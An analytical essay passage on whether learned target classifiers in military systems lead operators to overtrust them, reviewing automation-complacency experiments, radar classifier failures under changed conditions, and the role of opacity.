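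It isn't obvious which of these groups the operator of a learned classifier would resemble. A classifier's accuracy may change considerably between desert and snow, which suggests the group with the alternating routine. However, participants in the simulator could see each failure because the pointer sat off-centre for up to ten seconds, while an analyst who approves a wrongly labelled truck may never find out. A classifier's accuracy could therefore vary a great deal but seem constant to the operator. The same is true of rule-based systems, and Patriot crews who had trained on rote drills had little chance to see their system's accuracy vary.

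### Very reliable systems

A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than most equipment people use for serious work. The 1992 report speculated that complacency could do damage even with automation that was between 99% and 100% reliable, but it did not test any. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies at what they considered realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure across three sessions.

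Bailey and Scerbo's participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well as its reliability rose. Their monitoring also got worse with experience, and was worse when the displays took more mental effort to check. In the dissertation behind this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, were poorer monitors overall.

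This result supports the premise most directly, because the level of reliability did matter here. It can be reconciled with the 1992 result if complacency depends on how familiar failures are. The 87.5% routine still failed twice in every ten minutes, which is often enough to keep the possibility in mind, while one failure in three sessions may not be. The correlation between trust and poor monitoring is harder to interpret, because each may cause the other. People who trust the system have less reason to watch it, and if they watch it less, they see fewer of the failures that might reduce their trust.

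Other experiments found weaker effects of reliability or none. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants were about equally good at detecting failures on all three. Eye-tracking showed that they also divided their attention about equally, as if they had formed one opinion of the whole console. This result could matter for systems in which rules and classifiers feed the same screen. If operators trust everything on the screen equally, they will not trust the classifier more than the rules, however well it performs. They might, however, trust the weaker component more than its reliability warrants because it sits next to a better one.

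Only one of these experiments used military operators and a targeting task. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 qualified Army drone operators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Each operator flew a Gray Eagle drone on an hour-long simulated mission, looking for a high-value target in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, a fictitious target-identification program flagged armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to confirm or deny each alert. The program was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half, and all its errors were false alarms.

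Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between operators with the 90% program and those with the 70% program. The 90% group, however, agreed more strongly with one statement, that when uncertain they believed the system rather than themselves. The study was too small to settle much. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and a large effect, but the pandemic cut recruitment short and the effect was very small. The results also describe what operators thought of the program, not how often they confirmed a vehicle that didn't exist. Even a clear difference in trust would not have been evidence of overtrust, since the 90% program deserved more trust.

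The one larger pattern in the Army study involved fatigue. The gap in trust between the good program and the poor one was widest among the most tired operators, who had started their day at about 5:30 in the morning. This seems at odds with the medical literature. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift, when they are busy and the system has generally been reliable. But Wilson and colleagues divided 22 people by program and by three levels of fatigue, leaving fewer than four people per group on average. The result supports little more than the further research they suggested.

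### Noticing that an aid has got worse

Besides noticing individual failures, an operator may need to notice that a system has become less reliable, for instance because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which sixty people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that began at either 75% or 90% reliability. After a training phase, the aid's reliability either stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button labelled "Failure" when they thought the aid had got worse.

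From these responses the researchers estimated how far an aid's reliability would have to drop for half the participants to report a failure. After 100 images, the estimate was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the aid that began at 90%. The difference is larger when measured by the relative increase in errors. A fall from 75% to 72.5% increases errors by a tenth, while a fall from 90% to 85.4% increases them by almost half.

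That looks like good evidence that early reliability makes people slow to lose trust. The fitted model also gives the probability of a report when the aid had not deteriorated at all, however, and this complicates the picture. Working it through for a typical participant after 100 images gives the following:

| Drop in reliability | Reports a failure if the aid began at 75% | Reports a failure if the aid began at 90% |
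|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the 75% aid were quicker to report a small decline partly because they were more willing to report a decline at all, even when there was none. Those with the 90% aid raised fewer false alarms and were just as likely to notice a large drop. Tan and colleagues describe high initial reliability as changing the shape of people's responses, and don't conclude that it made them worse overall. For a targeting crew, the delay in noticing a decline with either aid may be more serious. After only 20 images, the estimated drop needed for half the participants to report a failure was over 15 points with both aids. The exact figure is unreliable because it is beyond the range the experiment tested, but it suggests that most people would not notice even a substantial decline until they had seen many more cases.

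### Why people miss rare failures

A reliable system gives its operators little practice at catching errors. A crew that handles 200 tracks in a shift would encounter 20 errors if the system were wrong 10% of the time, but only four if it were wrong 2% of the time. Those four may also have so little in common that catching one doesn't help the operator catch the next.

When failures are rare, a suspicious sign is also less likely to mean an error. In an invented example, an odd altitude reading accompanies 80% of a system's wrong labels and 10% of its correct ones. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a label with an odd reading has a 47% chance of being wrong. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, that chance is only 14%, because most odd readings now come with correct labels. An operator who checked the altitude and reasoned perfectly would be much more inclined to accept the label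 in the second case. People who expect few failures can therefore miss a larger share of them, even when they are paying full attention.

Attention is nevertheless the explanation with the most experimental support. In the 1993 study, people detected failures very efficiently when they only had to watch the gauges, however reliable the routine was, but missed failures when they also had to fly and manage fuel. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, found that experts as well as novices became complacent and that simple practice did not overcome this. It also found automation bias in teams. This is some reason for caution about the Navy's practice of having several sailors examine a track, since they may all defer to the same label.

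Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies selected from 890 papers and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. Checking whether a gauge's pointer is off-centre takes almost none. Deciding whether a grey shape in a drone image is a tank or a bus is much closer to diagnosis. An image analyst with nothing else to do might therefore still defer to a classifier, even though the people monitoring gauges stopped missing failures once they had no other work.

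The evidence on difficulty is inconsistent, however. Bailey and Scerbo found that harder monitoring tasks made a large difference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. People missed errors when the software gave no warning and acted on incorrect warnings, but neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often they did so. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

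The kind of error also affects how often people catch it. Participants in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm puts something on the screen that a person can examine, whereas a miss leaves the screen looking normal. The Patriot shootdowns came from false "hostile" labels, which this evidence suggests are easier to catch than misses. A classifier that leaves a real missile off the threat list would be harder to supervise than one that wrongly adds an airliner.

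People are poor judges of whether their attention has slipped, so they may not compensate when it does. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on around them) hardly matched objective measures. Endsley also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought the autopilot improved their awareness, although 45% reported becoming more complacent.

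### More automation and more reliable automation

Endsley's "automation conundrum" combines many of these findings. It holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over when it fails. Endsley argues that AI makes the problem worse, partly because it can operate in a wider range of circumstances than older automation and so leaves people less involved in the work. She infers this from the conundrum, and if she is right, the effect comes from AI's capability, so an equally capable set of rules would have the same effect.

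The psychologist Christopher Wickens describes a related pattern as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. The effect concerns the degree of automation, or how much of the job the machine does, rather than its reliability. A program that recommends a target has a lower degree of automation than one that also fires at it, even if both are right equally often. By that measure, Patriot's automatic mode was more highly automated than a classifier that labels vehicles in a photograph for an analyst to review, so the lumberjack effect would predict worse human performance when the older, rule-based system failed.

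Researchers also disagree about whether the effect found in laboratories occurs in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the critics found no effect because they did not test for it properly. The dispute matters for combat, where the work is complex and the operators are trained. Most laboratory participants were neither soldiers nor experts, and none were under fire.

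### How many errors get through

The number of uncaught errors depends on two quantities:

uncaught errors = machine's error rate × share of those errors that the operator misses

In a hypothetical example, a rule-based system mislabels 10% of tracks, and its operator misses 40% of those errors. A learned classifier mislabels 2%, but its operator has come to trust it and misses 80% of its errors.

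| System and conditions | Machine's error rate | Share missed | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, familiar conditions | 10% | 40% | 4% of tracks |
| Classifier, familiar conditions | 2% | 80% | 1.6% of tracks |
| Classifier, new conditions | 15% | 80% | 12% of tracks |

In familiar conditions, the classifier's operator misses 80% of its errors, twice the share missed with the rule-based system, but fewer than half as many errors get through because the classifier makes far fewer. If new conditions raise the classifier's error rate to 15% and the operator still misses 80% of the errors, undetected errors occur in 12% of cases, three times the 4% with the rule-based system. The two systems have the same rate of undetected errors when the classifier's error rate is 5%, since 80% of 5% is 4%.

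If the rules' error rate stays at 4%, the classifier would do worse overall only if new conditions accounted for more than about 23% of all tracks. But an average over many months of service can hide a disastrous week. Bad conditions are likely to cluster, for example in the first days of a war in an unfamiliar country, when crews have had the least time to notice that the system is doing badly.

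The comparison is also unfair to the classifier if only the classifier gets worse. New conditions hurt rules too, as Patriot's performance in Iraq suggests. If the rules' error rate also rose to 15% and their operator still missed 40% of the errors, errors would get through in 6% of cases. The classifier's 12% would be twice as high only because its operator misses more errors. If that operator noticed the change and began to catch 60% of them, the classifier's figure would also fall to 6%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how quickly the operator's trust falls, and the experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that people may need to see quite a few cases first.

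The assumption that the miss rate doubles is also questionable. In the 1992 experiment, the level of reliability did not significantly change the share of failures that people missed. If the same were true of classifiers, an operator would still miss 40% of errors, so a classifier with a 2% error rate would produce uncaught errors in only 0.8% of cases. Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that people do miss a larger share of failures when reliability is higher, but they do not give a miss rate that can be applied directly to a targeting crew.

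In the example, the operator's checks reduce errors from 10% to 4% of tracks with the rules, but only from 2% to 1.6% with the classifier in familiar conditions. A commander who looked only at these results could reasonably conclude that the operator adds very little and assign the person to other work. The operator would then be missing when conditions changed and the checks became valuable again.

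### Is this overtrust or good sense?

Arguably, people in these experiments behaved sensibly. Checking takes time and effort, and it makes sense to spend less of both on an aid that is right 98% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time. Bailey and Scerbo's participants trusted a more reliable system more, as calibrated trust requires. In the prescribing experiment, correct warnings greatly reduced the number of errors, and people who ignored the software would have lost that benefit. Relying on an aid may therefore be a good policy overall, even if it sometimes leads people to miss a failure.

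This objection is right that rising trust and falling vigilance are not enough to establish overtrust, but it doesn't explain the 1992 experiment as well. If the constant-reliability group had been making a sensible trade by watching the gauges less, it should have done better at something else, such as steering or fuel management. It had no measurable advantage on those tasks, and the alternating group caught far more failures. Both groups' routines had the same average reliability, so a difference in how much trust the routines warranted can't easily explain the gap either.

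Sensible reliance can also become overtrust without any change in the operator. An operator has good grounds to trust a classifier that has been right 98% of the time. If its accuracy then falls to 85% and the operator can't know this, the same trust is excessive, even though the operator hasn't reasoned badly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical example in which a usually reliable system is given an unfamiliar case, rates the risk of cancer as low with high confidence, and leads a busy clinician to stop considering alternatives.

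Another objection is that reliability does breed complacency, but machine learning has nothing to do with it. The routine in the 1992 experiment followed a script, and the experimenters invented the targeting program in the Army study. None of the experiments so far compared a learned classifier with rules. Patriot's history fits the objection well, since success in the Gulf War was enough to raise the Army's trust in software that ran entirely on written rules.

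This seems correct, and it means machine learning would deepen complacency only indirectly, by making systems more reliable than rules had. Any equally reliable system would have the same effect, including an excellent set of rules, but not a mediocre classifier. A military that replaced a 90% reliable rule-based system with a 98% reliable one should expect roughly the same change in its operators whether the new system used rules or a classifier, unless strange failures or reasoning that operators can't follow make a further difference.

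### Are fielded classifiers more reliable than rules?

Public figures are not enough to answer this question. The experimenters chose the 90% and 70% settings in the Army study, so those numbers don't measure the accuracy of any fielded drone software. For Lavender there is only the disputed figure of up to 10%, and for Patriot there is Hawley's 18% for the 2003 engagements.

The figures for Lavender and Patriot do not show that the classifier was better than the rules. Lavender's figure is a share of the people on a list, while Patriot's is a share of the times someone or something fired. People outside the Israeli military also cannot compare the base rates, because the share of militants among the people Lavender rated is not public. A useful comparison would run both kinds of system on the same tracks, in the same conditions, with thresholds set so that they found the same share of real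 targets, and then count how many friendly or civilian objects each wrongly labelled.

In many cases no such test is possible, because classifiers do work that rules never did. Patriot could sort aircraft by speed, altitude and radio replies because someone could write those criteria down. Nobody has managed to write useful rules for recognising a tank under trees in a drone photograph, so before classifiers an analyst had to examine the image. For such tasks, a classifier may increase reliance on machines simply because a machine now does the job, even if it is less accurate than the analyst was.

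## Do learned classifiers fail in stranger ways, and do operators notice?

The second premise of the argument is that learned classifiers fail in stranger ways than rules do, and with less warning. ARI, an American advocacy group, made a strong version of this claim in an April 2026 policy paper. It argued that systems such as Patriot run on if-then code, so their accidents were "retrospectively legible", while learned systems fail without the warning signs that operators of older software had been taught to recognise. This is a claim about both machines and people. Engineers have measured how classifiers fail on radar, infrared and ordinary images, usually with no operator involved, while psychologists have studied how people learn where an aid fails, mostly using aids without machine learning.

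### When conditions change

Training doesn't determine what a classifier will do with images unlike its training examples. Arnold and Toner (2021) note in *AI Accidents* that even subtle differences from the training data, if systematic, can cause failures.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most detailed public measurements. The group, at China's National University of Defense Technology, photographed 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene using an airborne synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground in any weather or light. They trained ten classifiers and tested them on images that differed from the training images in one respect at a time. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time.

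| What differed between training and test images | Accuracy across the ten classifiers |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 76.4–96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 60.9–89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 49.0–84.6% |
| Steepness of the view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 21.8–43.1% |
| Scene (trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland) | 12.9–33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 14.9–29.0% |

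Smaller training sets account for some of the loss, since the first test used about 68,000 training images and the others used between 19,000 and 28,000. But the polarisation and steepness tests used the same number of images, and the best classifier scored 84.6% on one and only 43.1% on the other.

An operator would have trouble guessing which of these changes reduce accuracy most. A new frequency band alters every echo but lowered the top score by only seven points, while turning the vehicles round lowered it by 67. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as the vehicles turned further from the directions used in training. One older network, VGG16, scored 8% when the vehicles had turned by about 120 degrees but 18% at 180 degrees, perhaps because the two sides of a vehicle look much alike on radar. Most of the other networks showed the same dip and recovery.

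Other failures are more regular. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the same collection of images, kept the amount of training data fixed, and varied only the steepness of the view. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Radar crews usually know the angle of their own images, so software could detect this kind of distribution shift. Shaya proposes that it compare the angle with the training data and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

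Learned classifiers sometimes fail in ordinary ways. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors on public thermal footage, and even their best configuration missed over 40% of the drones. It missed more when the drone was tiny, the background was a cluttered city, or the drone and background were at nearly the same temperature. A person watching the same footage would struggle too, and could probably name those conditions in advance.

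Camouflage is another foreseeable change, and developers can partly prepare for it. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They used image-generating models to add artificial foliage and netting to the training photographs. On real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, this raised the detector's mean average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects correctly) by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which is rarer in public images, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after they adapted the image generator to it. The method depends on developers knowing what the enemy's camouflage will look like.

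Developers can study season and weather in a similar way. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) re-renders simulated drone flights in different seasons and bad weather with the same camera and flight path, so any loss of accuracy must come from the conditions.

### How much of the failure comes from the background

A classifier can also learn to recognise something that happened to appear with the target in training. Shaya measured this by blanking out a square around each vehicle, then training and testing a network on what was left. One set of images was MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the 1990s. The network correctly identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time from a thin frame of ground around the edge of the image. On the Chinese images, it identified the right one of 40 vehicles 63.3% of the time. The square was the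 same size for every image in a set, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle.

This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. The test on new scenes is better evidence that it does. A network trained on whole images scored 96.8% in familiar scenes and 22.8% in new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had been causing some of the first network's errors there.

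Background cues, the usual explanation for failures of this kind, account for only a small part of this one. Removing the background recovered eight of the 74 points lost. The network that saw only the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so a developer who removed every background shortcut would still have a classifier that usually fails in a new place. Most of the loss must have come from changes in how the vehicles looked. Liu and colleagues point to buildings that hide part of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlap with it.

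Accuracy on whole images can also hide how much a classifier depends on the background. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and compared it with one first trained on ordinary photographs. The two were almost equally accurate on whole images, but SARATR-X scored four to six points higher when the vehicle was removed.

### Inputs altered to deceive

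An attacker can deceive a classifier by exploiting the way it adds up evidence. Someone with a copy of the classifier or a similar one can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the score of a wrong class. Each change can be tiny because there are so many pixels. For example, a simplified classifier might multiply 10,000 pixel values by weights of about 0.001 and add the results. Shifting every pixel by one brightness step out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score, would move the score by about 10, and a person would see no difference. Physical alterations have to be cruder. Arnold and Toner mention a well-known study in which a few small stickers caused computer-vision systems to ignore stop signs.

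ARI argues that a capable adversary can exploit any learned system whose outputs follow reproducibly from its inputs, and the same is true of written rules. An enemy pilot who knew Patriot's safe-passage corridors and speed limits could follow them to gain points toward being classified as friendly. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly note that armies have practised camouflage for centuries.

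A pilot who imitates a friendly flight fools both the rule-based system and its crew. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on the roofs of school buses so that a classifier labels the buses as enemy vehicles, but a person who examines the image can still see that they are buses. The stranger failure is therefore easier to catch, if somebody looks at the image and not only at the label.

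### The Air Force test of 2021

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military example of a classifier failing under new conditions. Defense One reported his remarks in December 2021 under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It was right only "maybe about 25 percent" of the time on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, yet its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data.

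The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which one caused the failure. The 25% is a spoken estimate, and the report doesn't give the number of images. The figure is at least believable, because a network that Shaya trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60 got 22.4% right, though on a harder task with 40 classes.

Writers still use this five-year-old case as evidence about current systems. Military Times repeated it in 2026 and described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One's report describes a test of an experimental program. The people running the test noticed the failure. The case provides no evidence about overtrust, because the report doesn't describe any operator acting on the program's output.

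### Were the failures of rules easier to foresee?

ARI's phrase "retrospectively legible" refers to explaining an accident after it has happened. Foreseeing one is harder, and the record of rule-based systems is unimpressive. Patriot misclassified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and radar interference as a ballistic missile, and on the Vincennes the reuse of a track number may have led the crew to read out another aircraft's descent. These are odd failures. In one of Arnold and Toner's fictional warnings about machine learning, a missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare for a series of launches. Patriot, which used written rules, made a very similar mistake in 2003.

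People had foreseen the general kind of failure in both technologies, but knowing about the weakness did not remove it. Testers knew before the war in Iraq that Patriot could confuse aircraft with missiles. According to Shaya, researchers reported in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were exploiting the background in MSTAR. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that testing on MSTAR does not normally reveal this dependence, because the same backgrounds appear in training and testing. Liu and colleagues knew about the problem and collected their images in several scenes, but Shaya found the same shortcut in their data.

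Rules have a clearer advantage in predicting how a particular case will be labeled. An engineer can work out on paper what label Patriot would give any proposed track, but has to run a classifier on an image to find out its label, and no one can collect every image the classifier might receive. Rules lose this advantage when the error occurs before they apply, as it did with the false track of 2003.

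Rules are also easier to repair than classifiers, because an engineer can change one condition and trace the effects. Retraining a classifier can improve its average accuracy while adding errors on images it used to get right.

These are advantages for engineers. ARI's claim about warning signs depends on operators having learned to recognise them, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had not.

ARI also gives an example of people noticing a classifier's failure. The image-recognition part of Maven was first trained on data from American operations in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, staff tried to use Maven to monitor the movement of refugees, found that it would not be useful, and added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. They didn't have to inspect any single label closely to see the problem, because the program was failing in general. One wrong label from a program that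 is usually right is much harder to notice.

### Learning where an aid fails

An aid's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. An operator who knows where the boundary lies can accept the aid's advice on one side and check it on the other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well participants hired online learned such boundaries while inspecting objects on a simulated assembly line.

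An automated adviser called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Participants could not judge this themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Participants learned the result after every choice, so they could gradually work out that Marvin failed on, say, small circles.

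Most participants improved with practice, but slowly. One first decided that small red circles were the problem, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 objects to realise that colour made no difference. Participants earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations to rule out.

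Irregular errors were harder still. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the boundary and never outside it, participants still learned to choose well. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share who chose correctly stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this. Because Marvin was right only 85% of the time outside the boundary, accepting its answer there was worth one cent on average instead of four, so participants gained little by locating the boundary.

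A classifier's errors are likely to seem irregular to its operators even when they follow a pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the machine can look identical to a person. For example, a radar classifier might consistently fail on one texture of gravel, but an analyst who isn't looking at the gravel would see only scattered mistakes. A Patriot operator who didn't know the point values could also have seen that system's errors as scattered. The Army could have given the operator those values, but a classifier's developers may not know that the gravel is causing the errors.

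People may also assume that a machine that handles one problem well will handle similar problems well, as a person would. Jatho and Kroll explain that a classifier trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that kind without improving on any other. An operator who has watched a system cope with rain on the lens could reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to cope with dirt.

In Bansal's experiment, fewer than half the participants trusted one irregular version of Marvin even in rounds when it was right, so the experiment does not show that unpredictable errors cause overtrust. The heavy penalty for accepting a wrong answer made this caution sensible, but a crew that fears an incoming missile may be more worried about rejecting a correct label. Suppose the crew judges ignoring a real missile to be four times as bad as firing at something harmless. It would then make sense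 to accept any "missile" label with more than a 20% chance of being right. Crews could therefore accept or reject nearly everything the same unpredictable aid tells them, depending on how bad they consider each kind of error.

The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, to filter out people who were not trying. Participants who accepted too much of Marvin's bad advice would also have scored low, so this step may have hidden some overtrust.

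### Errors that look absurd

Marvin's errors could not look absurd, because participants had no opinion of their own about the objects. The psychologist Poornima Madhavan and colleagues studied people who could form one. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid that missed hard-to-see targets for some of them and targets anyone could see for others. In a second experiment, the aid's easy errors also included false alarms. After easy errors, people trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult cases, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

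Judging a classifier by its mistakes on easy cases can mislead people, because what is easy for a person may have little to do with what is easy for the program. This is a sensible way to judge a human colleague, since a soldier who can't spot a tank in an open field is unlikely to spot one under trees. But a classifier that labels an obvious bus as a tank may still be better than its operator at finding real tanks in poor light.

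In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an aid in a memory task, and its failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Some people reject an aid before it can fail. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help.

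### Errors that look right

The second premise points towards overtrust only if operators miss the errors or believe them, and there are good reasons to expect many errors to be believable. In Stein and colleagues' camouflage experiment, the vehicles were close and usually easy to see, but similar ones were hard to tell apart. Six of the seven types they tested in camouflage shared features such as a turret, a hull and tracks. If a classifier mistakes one type of tank for another, the operator still sees a tank labelled as a type of tank.

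Shaya found a similar pattern when the training data had gaps. The network learned 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles, 45 degrees apart, and another ten types from only one of those angles. When tested on the ten types from the other angle, it recognised only 9% of the images and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30 types. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from the test angle. The network had probably learned to associate the angle itself with the 30 types. Shaya describes these errors as confident, but the experiment did not measure confidence scores.

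Whether an error looks absurd also depends on what the operator sees. If a bus is labelled "tank", the mistake is obvious in a daylight photograph. Few people could spot it in a grainy radar image, and nobody could on a map that shows only a red symbol. Older air-defence displays had the same limitation, since a radar track gives no picture of the aircraft.

The monitoring experiments found that misses are even harder to catch. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it misses one, even experienced operators may overlook a target they would have found without the tool.

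Some officials hope that operators will catch the errors by intuition. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for the service's battle-network programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if the service restricts AI to narrow uses, people can keep "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. That should help operators catch absurd outputs, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong output that looks as they expect.

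### When to expect overtrust and when to expect disuse

Strange failures should lead to disuse when operators see them, recognise them as mistakes and can manage without the aid. They should lead to overtrust when the errors are plausible or invisible and nobody tells operators the outcome, especially if rejecting a correct label seems more dangerous than accepting a wrong one. Rare failures add to the overtrust because operators have few errors to learn from. Little research has compared these situations directly, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), so these predictions combine results from experiments that used very different tasks.

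An operator can also trust the same classifier too much on some vehicles and too little on others. In another of Shaya's tests, with a gap of 30 degrees, the network recognised 81.1% of images of the 30 well-covered vehicle types and 28.7% of images of the other ten. If all 40 types appeared equally often, its overall accuracy would be about 68%. An operator who learned that average, but not which types were missing from the training data, would check the well-covered vehicles more than necessary and accept far too many wrong labels for the rest.

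## Does it matter that nobody can read the classifier's reasons?

An operator who doesn't know which vehicle types were missing from a classifier's training data might still catch some of its bad labels if the screen showed what led to each one. Learned classifiers can't readily show this, and the argument's third premise is that their opacity makes operators overtrust them. Küsters and Conradie (2026) make a recent version of this claim in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, arguing that human oversight of AI targeting often does little more than meet the formal requirement, in part because of the systems' opacity, along with automation bias, incentives and political pressure.

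### From opacity to overtrust

Endsley gives the argument in more detail in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. The title refers to a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes the work left to people more crucial and more difficult. Endsley adds five ironies of AI, two of which concern opacity. As systems become more intelligent and adaptive, people become less able to understand them, and less able to tell what their limits are and when to use them.

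The argument starts from mental models, the pictures people form of how a machine works. An operator with a good one knows which information matters and what the machine is likely to do next. A learned system has no distinct rules to study, so users have to build their mental models from experience. Endsley cites research by Druce and others in which people formed highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and were slow to correct them. Retraining can also change the system without users noticing, so a mental model that was once accurate may now be wrong. Developers may not know the limits of the training data, and users, who are generally different people, are even less likely to. Without an accurate mental model or knowledge of those limits, an operator has no sound basis for deciding when to doubt the machine.

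Rule-based automation has some of the same problems. Endsley describes ordinary automation as complex and opaque, and claims only that a good mental model of AI is even harder to form. Rule-based software also changes with updates, but when a developer changes a rule about minimum speed, they can tell crews the old and new figures. Nobody can summarise a change to a classifier's millions of weights that way, so its developer can report only how the labels changed on the images tested.

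A poor mental model can lower trust instead of producing overtrust. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work that found complexity lowers trust when users struggle to follow the process. Endsley's explanation of overtrust also relies on people's tendency to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, which favours confirming it. This would happen with a rule-based recommendation as well. Opacity makes it worse only if seeing the reason would have led people to reconsider, which experiments can test.

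### Predictable or understandable

Operators may need to know what a system will do more than they need to know why. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses predictability and understandability together but defines them separately. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of why it does it. Either property can occur alone. An analyst may learn over a year that a classifier mislabels trucks in snow without knowing why. An engineer could read every one of Patriot's rules without foreseeing that interference between radars would lead the system to apply them to a missile that did not exist.

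Even a reliable system is only partly predictable. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may work as designed, but its operators don't know what it will encounter underground, so they can't say in advance exactly what it will do. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and of a computer that always gives the same output for the same input. Wood thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the system will do in a given situation.

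Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons, applies a similar standard to commanders. In a podcast on autonomous weapons, its staff argue that commanders need to know what falls within the system's target profile, meaning the conditions under which it would strike, but don't need to know how to program it. Written rules make this standard easy to meet, because the rules are the target profile. A classifier's target profile is whatever its weights lead it to classify as a target. The developers may call this profile "tanks" when in practice it also includes some unknown set of tractors, buses and patches of churned mud.

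### Two consoles with the same symbol

A system can be opaque to its operators, its engineers, or both. Wood distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many interacting parts for a person to follow, from systems that are opaque in principle, because they learned their criteria. Wood thinks the Aegis system on the Vincennes was probably opaque in practice but not in principle. Its engineers could have explained an output that its crew could not.

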